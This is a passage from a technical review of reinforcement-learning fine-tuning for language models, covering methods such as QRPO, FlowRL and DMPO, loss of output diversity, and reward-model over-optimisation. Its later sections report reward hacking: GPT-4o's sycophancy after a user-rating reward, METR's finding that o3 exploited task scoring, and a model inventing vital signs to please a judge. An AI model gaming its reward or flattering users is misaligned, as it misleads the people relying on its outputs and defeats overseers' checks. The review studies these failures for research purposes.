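QRPO came first or tied for first in every row. But SimPO beat REBEL in all four chat comparisons, even though REBEL targets π* and SimPO does not, so these scores are a poor measure of distance from the optimum. The best chat results came at β = 0.0003, where the optimum makes only about the top 0.2% of reference outputs more likely. On Magpie-Air, QRPO estimated each quantile from a single reference output, so each estimate could only be 0 or 1. These estimates were good enough to train a good chat model but far too coarse to identify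 the top 0.2%.

DPO and SimPO also used less information, because their training data included only which answer the reward model preferred. Their policies favoured longer answers, a bias that was much weaker in policies trained on the reward scores themselves. The comparison did not include PPO or GRPO, so it does not show whether policy gradients cause policies to miss the optimum.

### FlowRL learns the constant

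When the training outputs come from the current policy, direct fitting is nearly the same thing as policy gradient training. Differentiating QRPO's squared error with the samples held fixed gives an update proportional to

E[ ( R_q(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β log Z_q ) ∇log π(y) ]

This is REINFORCE with the KL penalty in the reward and β log Z_q as the baseline. The expected gradient is that of the reverse KL to π*, and the baseline affects only the noise in the gradient estimate. The baseline equals the highest average penalized reward any policy can attain, so the average advantage is negative until training reaches π*. Chung and colleagues' results suggest that such a high baseline would slow the policy's early commitment to one answer.

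Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, use the same squared error but train a small extra network to predict log Z for each prompt. In its basic form, the method minimises the reverse KL to π*, as ordinary penalised training does, although they present it as a shift from maximising reward to matching a distribution.

The version they ran differs in several ways:

w × ( log Z + (1/|y|) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − 15 r̂(y) )²

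Here |y| is the length in tokens, r̂ is the reward normalised within the group as in GRPO, and w is a clipped importance weight. The 15 multiplies the reward, so it corresponds to a penalty strength of 1/15. Dividing the log ratio by the length weakens the penalty further, to an effective strength of 1/15,000 for a 1,000-token response.

The division also breaks the rule that equally good answers keep their reference ratio. Suppose the reference is right 40% of the time, and half of its correct answers are 500 tokens long and half are 1,000. If the loss reached zero with the normalised rewards held fixed, the longer answers would get 64% of the probability and the shorter ones 36%, whereas π* would keep them equal.

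FlowRL beat GRPO on average across six mathematics benchmarks, by 10 points with a 32-billion-parameter model and by 3 with a 7-billion-parameter one, but lost to it at both sizes on AMC 2023. The larger GRPO model also fell from 27.0% to 19.0% on Minerva, which suggests a weak baseline run. Removing the importance weight cut the smaller FlowRL model's average from 35.6% to 26.7%, a drop of 8.9 points, compared with its 3-point lead over GRPO.

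Zhu and colleagues measured diversity by asking GPT-4o-mini to judge the variety of solutions to AIME problems. FlowRL's score was nearly double that of PPO, the best of the other methods. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, FlowRL beat GRPO by 4.7 points in single-attempt accuracy and by 4.0 points in success within 16 attempts, so the gain in coverage was no larger than the gain in accuracy.

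### DMPO matches shares within a group

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame reverse KL for lost diversity and try to approximate forward KL instead. Their method, DMPO, avoids Z by working within the group of responses that GRPO already samples. Response i has a target share p_i and a policy share q_i:

p_i = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α)

q_i = exp(φ_i) / Σ_j exp(φ_j), where φ_i = log π(y_i) / |y_i|

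DMPO adds a matching term, the average of (p_i − q_i)², to GRPO's loss. The temperature α controls how much more probability the target gives to answers with higher rewards. The target does not depend on the reference policy, so the matching term pulls equally good answers of equal length towards equal probability. MARA does the same by changing the reward.

DMPO only loosely approximates forward KL. True forward KL becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an output that the target includes. DMPO samples its groups from the policy, so an answer the policy no longer produces adds nothing to the loss. Li and colleagues chose squared error because it is bounded, which keeps training stable but also weakens the penalty for dropping an answer. Averaging log-probabilities per token also changes the target. For two 400-token responses with rewards of 1 and 0, α = 1 gives target shares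 of 73% and 27%, but matching them requires the first response to be e^400 times as likely as the second.

The table compares these methods with GRPO. The first three rows come from Zhu and colleagues and the others from Li and colleagues. For the optimisation tasks, such as finding short routes, the scores are solution quality as a percentage of a standard solver's result, and invalid solutions count as zero.

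| Test | GRPO | FlowRL | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-32B | 38.3 | 48.4 | – |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.5 | 35.6 | – |
| LiveCodeBench, single attempt | 32.8 | 37.4 | – |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 42.5 | 40.2 | 44.5 |
| Optimisation tasks with images | 38.4 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Optimisation tasks in text | 40.1 | – | 43.9 |

FlowRL was ahead in mathematics, but it fell behind when another team ran it on a different model and dataset. DMPO led in its own paper, but its matching term alone scored 38.5 on the image tasks, almost the same as GRPO. DMPO's gain therefore depends on combining its two losses, and a combined loss does not fit the policy to a single known distribution.

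The evidence that DMPO preserves diversity is indirect, because neither solution quality nor entropy measures how many distinct good solutions the policy can still produce. DMPO's better solutions suggest that its policy searched more widely, but the policy's entropy was lower than GRPO's. Li and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as a sign of confident, structured reasoning. A policy can have lower entropy and still produce a wider range of good solutions if it writes fewer bad ones.

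### What a clean comparison would require

A better score could come from any of the changes that accompany the new loss.

| Method | Loss | What a perfect fit would give | Training outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | logistic loss on pairs | π*, if the labels and coverage are adequate | fixed pairs |
| QRPO | squared error in each log ratio | π* for the quantile reward | fixed, in these experiments |
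| FlowRL | squared error, equivalent to reverse KL only in its basic form | a reweighting that depends on length | recent policy |
| DMPO | squared error within groups, plus GRPO's loss | no known formula | recent policy |

Researchers have measured the distance to the target only on much smaller problems. In Zhao and colleagues' infilling task, DPG, which fits the target by minimizing forward KL, came closer to it than PPO did. DPG still fell well short, even though it learned from exact samples of the target.

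QRPO's known constant would allow the same measurement on a large model. For any policy π, the optimality gap on the quantile reward is

β log Z_q − E_π[ R_q(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

One can estimate the expectation by sampling from the trained policy and ranking each output against fresh reference samples. At β = 0.1, the best attainable score is 0.77. A policy with an average quantile of 0.9 and a KL of 3 nats from the reference scores 0.60, so its gap is 0.17 and its distance from the optimum is 0.17/0.1 = 1.7 nats. To test the optimiser much more directly than benchmark accuracy does, one could train GRPO and QRPO on the same quantile reward, with the same β, prompts and starting model, and compare their gaps. GRPO would need a correct KL gradient and no division by the standard deviation, because otherwise its objective would have a different optimum.

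## Which departures from the optimum cost diversity?

The optimality gap does not measure whether a policy has lost good answers. In the running example, losing the good answer b and losing the wrong answer c produce gaps of similar size, although only the loss of b would matter to a user. Researchers therefore have to measure variety directly, and their findings depend on which measure they choose.

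### Four measures of variety

*Token entropy* is the average entropy of the policy's next-token distributions. It takes little compute, but it can rise with uncertainty over wrong answers as well as with variety among correct ones. If answers a and b are correct and c is wrong, a policy with probabilities (0.75, 0.25, 0) is always right and keeps both correct answers, and its entropy is 0.56 nats. A policy with probabilities (0.6, 0, 0.4) has lost b and is wrong 40% of the time, yet its entropy is higher, at 0.67 nats.

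*Semantic variety* compares the meanings of whole outputs, usually by converting each output to a vector and averaging the distances between the vectors. It discounts rewording, but a wrong answer still adds to it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* found that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect token-level and semantic diversity differently, so token-level measures can't replace semantic ones.

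Pass@k counts only successes, so wrong answers don't inflate it directly. But a policy that repeats one correct solution scores 100% at every k. Guessing also raises pass@k when k is large. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Coverage of viewpoints is the share of responses that take each position on a question with no single correct answer. It does not measure whether the model can still argue for a neglected position when a user asks.

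### An early comparison on summaries

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by PPO with β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. The PPO model used far fewer distinct word sequences than the supervised model, and its summaries were much closer in meaning. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradicted or implied each other, showed no meaningful difference. The measures also differed little between models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because the measures suit short outputs.

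The optimum itself could account for some of this loss, since a weak penalty amplifies small differences in reward. But raising β reduced the variety of summaries even more, and their quality too. The optimum's entropy need not rise steadily with β; in the running example, it is 0.92 nats at β = 0.5 and 0.90 under the reference. However, as β grows, the optimum must approach the supervised model, which was much more varied. A likely explanation is therefore that training failed to follow the optimum, though Kirk and colleagues did not measure how far the trained policies were from it.

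They also compared single summaries of different posts. PPO lost only a little variety across posts, while best-of-16 with the same reward model was about as varied as the supervised model, or more varied, on the first two measures, so the reward model alone doesn't explain the sameness across posts. But best-of-16 can diverge by at most 1.84 nats from the distribution it samples, and PPO may have moved much further.

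### Entropy falls when accuracy rises

In runs that do nothing to preserve entropy, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance R and entropy H follow

R = −a exp(H) + b

where a and b are fitted constants. They interpret the value at H = 0, which is b − a, as a ceiling on performance. According to a 2025 blog summary of *The Entropy Mechanism*, the experiments covered eleven open models and three algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

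Their explanation starts from how a softmax responds to a small change Δz in its logits:

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π, Δz )

The covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. Under the natural gradient, Δz is the learning rate times the advantage, so entropy falls when more likely tokens have higher advantages. At the start of the running example, the most likely answer, c, is wrong, so the covariance between log probability and advantage is −0.23 and the first steps raise entropy. By the time the success rate reaches 83% under the natural gradient, the covariance is +0.14 and entropy is falling.

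Cui and colleagues report that the covariance was mostly positive during training and matched the changes in entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak rank correlations between the two, and suggests this may be because the theory assumes plain stochastic gradient descent while practical training uses a different optimiser. That would undermine the step of replacing the logit change with the advantage, but not the formula above, which holds for any small change in the logits.

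Neither the formula nor the fitted curve shows that training has missed π*. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives approximately the same curve for policies that are exact exponential tilts of a starting model. Entropy can fall because accuracy rises, and the main confusion in the debate about entropy collapse is mistaking that fall for a loss of variety among correct answers. Huang and colleagues avoid this by measuring the entropy of correct answers separately. Counting the distinct correct answers that remain also avoids it.

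Cui and colleagues' remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrict updates on the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. The documentation of verl, a library for this kind of training, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. Ordinary training therefore seems to discard some uncertainty that would have helped exploration, although higher accuracy doesn't show that the policy kept more distinct solutions.

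### When the base model overtakes

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models when k, the number of attempts per problem, is small, but the base models overtake them when k is large. The paper concludes that training shifts probability towards rewarded paths the base model could already find and does not add new ones.

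A test with two problems shows how the curves cross. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and the other in 1%, while the trained model solves them in 80% and 0.01%. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 40% of the problems on average and the base model 15.5%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 96% on average and the trained model 51%.

With pass-or-fail rewards, the theoretical optimum never makes a training problem harder to solve, so this crossing on the training problems is an effect of training. On new problems, imperfect generalisation can also cause it.

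Later work disputes how general Yue and colleagues' conclusion is. ProRL and a controlled study by Abdulsalam and colleagues both reported that training extended what a model could solve. Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains in their recount, which supports Yue and colleagues on balance but does not support an absolute limit. Lucky guesses on tests with short numerical answers could also explain some of the base models' lead at large k.

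Training settings also affect coverage. Removing the upper clipping limit raised pass@32 without lowering single-attempt accuracy, so at least some of the loss is avoidable.

### Collapse after the training problems are solved

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studied a task where distinct correct answers could be counted. A one-layer Transformer had to write a path between two nodes of a directed graph with 100 nodes. After supervised training on random paths, it received a reward of 1 for any valid path. Without a KL penalty, it reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but the number of distinct valid paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model wrote only one path per pair. As the variety disappeared, further training lowered accuracy on new pairs.

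Once every sampled path is valid, all rewards are equal and the average gradient is zero. Wang and colleagues' algorithm subtracts no baseline, so it still reinforces whichever paths it happens to sample. They measure the damage by the KL divergence from a uniform distribution U over the n valid next nodes to the policy:

KL(U‖π) = log Σ exp(z_k) − (1/n) Σ z_k − log n

Here z_k is the logit of valid node k. The divergence is convex in the logits, so zero-mean noise cannot lower its expected value. This holds for any starting probabilities, whereas noise lowers expected entropy only under a curvature condition. Both results can hold because the divergence is very sensitive to the rarest valid node, which noise can make rarer even when entropy does not fall.

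GRPO would behave differently at this point, because a group of equally rewarded outputs produces no reward gradient. The long collapse after perfect accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about current practice than about policy gradients without a baseline.

A stronger KL penalty kept more distinct paths but lowered training accuracy. The optimum also loses accuracy as it gains diversity, so the objective explains at least part of the loss. Wang and colleagues also tested Q-learning, which trains each logit to predict future reward. With rewards for individual steps, the logits of all valid next nodes converge to 1, which preserves variety. Unlike π*, this target makes valid steps equally likely whatever the reference preferred. The logits of some invalid steps converge to 0, so at a sampling temperature of 1, a valid step is only about 2.7 times as likely as one of those.

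### Collapse without sampling noise

In *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025) assume exact expected gradients, which rules out sampling noise. They model reasoning as a Markov chain, in which the next step depends only on the current one. A chain of reasoning is hard if it includes at least one transition that the base model rarely makes. They prove that, without a KL penalty, REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO drive the probability of valid hard chains towards zero. The optimal penalised sampler instead multiplies each step's base probability by exp(advantage/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. This keeps hard chains available if β is large enough.

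The table gives the percentage of each kind of chain in their simulation. The last method discards samples that the policy already produces easily.

| Method | Valid, easy | Valid, hard | Invalid | Easy-to-hard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7 | 8.1 | 70.3 | 2.7 |
| REINFORCE | 94.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 27.5 |
| PPO | 91.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 17.0 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.5 | 16.3 | 37.3 | 2.9 |
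| Rejecting easy samples | 49.6 | 17.4 | 33.0 | 2.8 |

The penalised version almost preserves the base model's ratio, while PPO makes it about six times as large. But the unpenalised objective itself causes this collapse, so this is not a clean case of training missing its optimum. The policy receives only the type of question and can't pick a hard chain when a particular question needs one. Always using the easy chain therefore maximises expected reward, because it gives the right answer to about 73% of the questions and no hard chain does so for more than about 13%. The penalised policy also produces invalid chains 37% of the time, so the comparison does not hold reward equal.

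### Losses on prompts outside training

The same simulation included another task that training did not reward. PPO cut the share of valid chains on that task from 21% to 3%, while GRPO with the penalty raised it to 56%. Because each step depends only on the current state, the tasks share transitions, so training on one changes the policy's behavior on the other. A language model conditions on the whole prompt and can separate tasks better, but it still uses the same weights for every prompt.

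*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) reports such a side effect in language models. Dierking and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or RLHF to train models towards one end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, one for each end. The models increasingly gave the trained view when the prompt specified none, which the paper calls *default collapse*. This collapse extended to new topics and to free-form answers, although training used only multiple-choice questions.

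The optimum explains much of the shift on the training questions. If the base model is evenly split between two views and one earns 0.5 more reward, the optimum at β = 0.1 favours that view by 148 to 1. Sampling noise cannot have caused the shift in the RLHF runs, because they computed the expected reward and the penalty exactly over the answer options.

The models also became less able to take the opposite view when the prompt explicitly asked for it, and a weaker KL penalty made this decline larger. The objective did not require this change, since the training questions contained no such instructions. A policy with separate probabilities for every prompt would have stayed as steerable as before, so the loss of steerability must spread through weights shared across prompts.

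Most failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Training the Llama model further to identify the matching answer restored both recognition and steering from near zero to over 90% and left the default largely unchanged. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may have helped.

Dierking and colleagues also propose penalizing the divergence between the model's mix of views and a chosen target mix. This penalty changes the optimal share of each view but not the relative probabilities of responses within a view. If the base model and the target are both evenly split, a penalty of strength ζ reduces the optimal odds of the favoured view from exp(Δ/β) to exp(Δ/(β + ζ)), where Δ is the reward difference. With Δ = 0.5 and β = ζ = 0.1, the odds fall from 148:1 to 12:1. The practical version pools responses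 across prompts, so a model could meet an even target by always taking one side on half the prompts and the other side on the rest.

### The causes compared

The table compares each departure with the ideal optimum for the stated β. It doesn't include training without the KL penalty, because removing the penalty changes the optimum.

| Departure | Diversity relative to the optimum | Strongest evidence | Does an experiment isolate it? |
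|---|---|---|---|
| Network cannot represent π* | Can lose a good answer | Exact example with two independent bits | No; tests of adapter rank measured only accuracy |
| Prompts share weights | Lower on prompts outside training | Loss of steerability under one-sided training | Partly; exact RLHF runs exclude sampling noise |
| Sampling noise | Lower among equally good answers | Proof for the planning task | Only in simple models; random rewards give mixed results in language models |
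| Gradient steps favour likelier answers | Lower among equally good answers | Ratio of a to b widens from 3:1 to 6.2:1 at the optimum's success rate | Yes, in exact calculations; not in language models |
| Upper clipping limit | Lower | Removing it raises pass@32 at equal accuracy | Yes |
| Lower clipping limit | Higher entropy | One update from identical copies of a model | Yes, for entropy only |
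| k3 penalty as a loss | Higher or lower | Keeps more wrong answers, but lets a rare high-scoring output dominate | Yes, in exact calculations; variety among correct answers in language models is untested |
| Training never samples a rare output | Higher or lower | Missing d loses an output, but at β = 0.1 it also prevents d from dominating | Only by calculation |
| Stopping early | Usually higher when β is small | Exact natural-gradient path; distinct paths keep falling in the planning task | Yes, in simple models |

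The upper clipping limit has the best evidence of reducing diversity in full-sized language models. The feedback that favours likelier answers may matter more over a long training run, but the exact calculations leave out how Adam and shared weights alter it.

Loosening the upper limit raises entropy, so tightening it would probably lower entropy. Tightening it would also make the policy change less on each batch, so after a fixed number of steps the policy could be closer to the reference and look more varied. To separate these effects, an experiment would have to compare policies at equal reward and count the distinct correct answers each one produces.

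## Which departures increase reward exploitation, and which limit it?

No policy gets more proxy reward than the ideal optimum at the same KL from the reference. A policy that gets less than this optimum often exploits the reward model less too, unless it has moved towards outputs where the reward model's errors are larger.

Suppose each output's proxy reward is its quality plus an error. Under the reference policy, quality and error are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising the mean of either by m adds m²/2 nats of KL divergence from the reference. All four policies below have a KL divergence of 2 nats.

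| Policy | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Gain from errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal optimum | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Shifts only quality | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Wastes half its KL on features that affect neither | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shifts only the error | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The last three policies have the same proxy reward and the same KL, and therefore the same optimality gap, yet one gains more true reward than the optimum and another gains none. How much a policy exploits its reward depends on both the size of the gap and the direction in which the policy departs from the optimum.

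### Measuring exploitation with a synthetic true reward

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. They used this model to label 90,000 comparisons, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on them. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n.

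With d = √KL, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − γd)

PPO: d(α − γ log d)

The constants α and γ depend on the method and the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2γ) and returns to zero at four times the KL at its peak. The PPO curve peaks at d = exp(α/γ − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at its peak, if the fit holds that far. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller γ, so their gold reward declined less.

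They attribute the decline in gold reward mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Independent noise alone, as in the table above, would slow the growth of gold reward but not reverse it.

PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Some of that KL probably went to changes that don't affect the reward, which delays both improvement and exploitation. The two methods looked more similar when compared at equal proxy reward. PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward but reached a higher peak gold reward.

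### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of these PPO runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, policies earned more proxy reward at a given KL, but their gold reward at that KL did not measurably improve. More proxy reward at the same KL means the policy is closer to the ideal optimum, so in this experiment, getting closer at a fixed KL only increased exploitation. The penalty also stopped the policy earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL, so Gao and colleagues compare its effect to early stopping. They warn that the result may be sensitive to PPO's settings.

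"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports that PPO's built-in limit on each policy update seemed to lead to less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

Later experiments mostly agree. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a judge model's scores, both without a KL penalty and with four penalty weights β from 0.001 to 0.1. When a larger model rescored the outputs, exploitation was similar at every β. However, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) eliminated the decline with a single reward model at β = 0.2, but lost considerable performance. Both results make sense if the penalty mostly determines where the policy stops, since a weak penalty lets it pass the peak and a strong one can stop it well before. *Wasserstein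 Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a last resort because it limits the damage from a flawed proxy without repairing the proxy.

Methods that fit the policy directly to preference data, such as DPO, also over-optimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the PPO formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace gold reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that the performance of such methods peaked after 30–40% of the training data, then fell as KL grew.

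### How far can a given amount of data take the policy?

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) did not train a policy, so their results contain no policy training error. They drew 8,192 reference responses to each of 128 prompts and weighted them by exp(r/β) to approximate the ideal optimum. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and trained smaller proxies on M of its comparisons.

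The highest true reward over all values of β grew roughly linearly with √log M. Best-of-n followed the same pattern. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%. The exact formula is uncertain, because log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but increasing M clearly has diminishing returns. No optimiser was involved, so the limit comes from the proxy and the objective. The theory behind the formula also suggests that the KL a developer allows should grow only with log M. Beyond that point, the data no longer supports further gains in true reward.

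The method can only select outputs from the sampled pool, and with 8,192 responses its KL is at most about 9 nats. A trained policy can reach a much larger KL. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also shows theoretically, for a softened version of best-of-n, that an intermediate penalty is best when the proxy has errors.

### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues changed the proxy reward instead of constraining the policy. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. One method used the lowest of the five scores as the reward. Another subtracted a multiple of the scores' variance from their average, so an output that only one model rated highly received a lower reward.

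The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true reward. Even with a quarter of the preference labels flipped, neither conservative method over-optimised under best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, but averaging the five scores without a deduction did. Under PPO, the two conservative methods reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty, β = 0.01, to eliminate it. This penalty was a twentieth of what a single reward model required and did not noticeably reduce performance.

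An ensemble changes the ideal optimum by lowering the reward of outputs on which its members disagree. It does not protect against errors that all members share, and models trained on the same data are likely to share some. Later evidence is also less favourable. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that a three-model ensemble with the variance deduction won only about 6% of comparisons on a summarisation task, whether each model had 410 million or 1 billion parameters. The paper's own method, SignCert-PO, won 60%. Because the comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, it may understate what a well-tuned ensemble can do.

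### Changing the direction of training

SignCert-PO suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, whereas an ordinary KL penalty discourages every change from the reference policy, even where the reward is accurate. In experiments on a 1-billion-parameter policy, raising the penalty weight β kept the KL low but also reduced exploration. SignCert-PO reached the highest peak true reward, at a moderate KL.

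*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective, which favours policies whose reward changes little when their parameters change. The argument is that similar outputs receive very different proxy rewards at a sharp peak, so some of those rewards must be wrong if true quality varies smoothly between similar outputs.

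In one run, a small Qwen model was trained on school mathematics with a judge model's scores as the reward. The gradient norm rose just as the true reward collapsed, and penalising the gradient norm prevented the collapse. The proof supporting this penalty assumes continuous actions, not text, and does not rule out broad regions where the proxy is wrong. A policy that always gives the same overrated answer also has a gradient of zero, so the penalty works only if it takes effect before the policy reaches that state.

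### Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

A reward model's accuracy is the share of output pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, but policy gradients depend on those differences. In the running example, rewards of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 for a, b and c give the same ranking as rewards of 1, 1 and 0, but the first gradient step is a hundred times smaller.

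*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise true reward by a set amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward model's scores under the initial policy. Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet fast with an almost entirely inaccurate one that scores one good output far above the rest, even if it ranks the others wrongly. The proof of this contrast assumes one logit per output and exact gradients.

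They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using another reward model as the true reward and putting all rewards on a common scale. Four of the rewards they used were:

| Reward used in training | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's own outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Proxy trained on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
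| True reward with the differences compressed | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one proxy raised true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training, true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall. After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs, though these figures come from only a handful of reward models.

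The objective itself causes part of the effect. At β = 0.5, the theoretical optimum for rewards of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.50 succeeds only 40.5% of the time, so a policy could converge perfectly and still barely improve. Slow training adds to the effect by leaving the policy short of that optimum.

A reward with high variance can still be exploited. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in proxy reward for every initial policy, but it was inaccurate, and true reward did not rise as much. Low variance limits exploitation by slowing all learning, so developers need a reward model that is accurate as well as high in variance.

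### A guarantee that assumes perfect training

A developer can also use a small number of expert labels to correct the proxy before training. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, ask which outputs the experts should label. A sample from the reference seldom contains the rare outputs that the proxy overrates, but training may later make those outputs common.

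They propose *envelope sampling* to choose which outputs to label. For each output, they find the highest probability it could have at the ideal optimum for any reward function close to the current proxy. They then normalise these values into a distribution and sample from it, so rare outputs that training might amplify are labelled more often.

Let h be the true reward, r the corrected proxy, and π_h and π_r their ideal optima. Let J_h be the penalised objective with h as the reward, and ρ the distribution of labelled outputs. With β as the penalty strength (the paper uses its inverse), the guarantee is

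J_h(π_h) − J_h(π_r) ≤ (C/2β) Var_ρ(h − r)

C is the largest factor by which any output is more probable under an optimum on the path from π_r to π_h than under ρ. Envelope sampling minimises the worst-case value of C.

The bound applies only if training ends exactly at π_r. For any other policy π, adding and subtracting J_h(π_r) gives

J_h(π_h) − J_h(π) = [J_h(π_h) − J_h(π_r)] + β KL(π‖π_r) + E_π[r − h] − E_π_r[r − h]

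The theorem bounds the term in brackets. The next term is the optimality gap on the corrected proxy, and the last two compare how much r overrates the outputs of π and of π_r, a difference that can be negative. Suppose r still overrates output d, the one-in-a-million worthless answer with a score of 3. At β = 0.1, a policy that never finds d then has a shortfall of 2.29 + 0.71 − 3.00 = 0, so it is at the optimum of the true reward even though it misses the optimum of the flawed proxy.

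The difference can also be positive, so a guarantee for real training would need two additions. One is a measured or proven bound on the optimality gap. The other is labels that cover the outputs of the trained policy. If C_π is the largest ratio of π's probability for an output to ρ's, the last two terms add at most

(√C + √C_π) √Var_ρ(h − r)

This bound shrinks only in proportion to the standard deviation of the remaining error. If the ratios are held fixed, cutting the variance by a factor of 100 makes the original bound 100 times smaller but this one only 10 times smaller.

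In the paper's simulations, training missed the theoretical optimum most often when the penalty was weak. On small problems with a known tilted target, Adam with sampled gradients came within a total variation distance of 0.01 of the target in all 486 runs at β = 2, but in only 81 at β ≈ 0.17. Using exact gradients raised that 81 to 270, and natural gradient steps reached the target every time. Sampling noise therefore explains only some of the failures.

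Envelope sampling still did better in an experiment with real training. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes, and an automatic judge rewarded completeness, even when the model had invented vital signs. A stronger model, standing in for physicians, labelled eight notes, and the judge was corrected by rewriting its scoring guide. After DPO, 19.8% of notes contained at least three invented vital signs when the judge had been corrected on ordinary samples, compared with 1.0% when it had been corrected on envelope samples. The original model's rate was 1.6%. These are averages over three seeds, and no physician checked the notes.

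### Exploitation in frontier systems

Developers and evaluators have reported related behaviour in much larger systems. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's report, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), explains that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI testing organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. The rate was below 1% on a broader set of tasks, where the model usually could not see the scoring code.

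We cannot tell from either report which departure from the optimum caused the behaviour. Neither gives the penalty strength, the reference policy or the trained policy's KL divergence from it. After GPT-4o's reward changed, the theoretical optimum may itself have been sycophantic. METR's scoring code was not o3's training reward, so METR's tests show that o3 exploits scorers but not how it learned to do so. A flawed training reward, a weak penalty or generalisation through shared weights could each produce this behaviour.

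To tell these explanations apart, an outside researcher would need the training reward, the KL penalty coefficient β, and the probabilities of sampled outputs under both the trained and reference policies. Even then, a system trained without a KL penalty has no unique optimum to compare it with, and an exploit that earns the maximum reward counts as optimal.

### The causes compared

The table compares each departure with the theoretical optimum at the stated β. The departures that limit exploitation can also keep the policy from learning good answers.

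| Departure | Effect on exploitation | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limited network capacity | Unclear | Two policy sizes over-optimised about equally under PPO, but smaller models relied more on length under DPO-type training |
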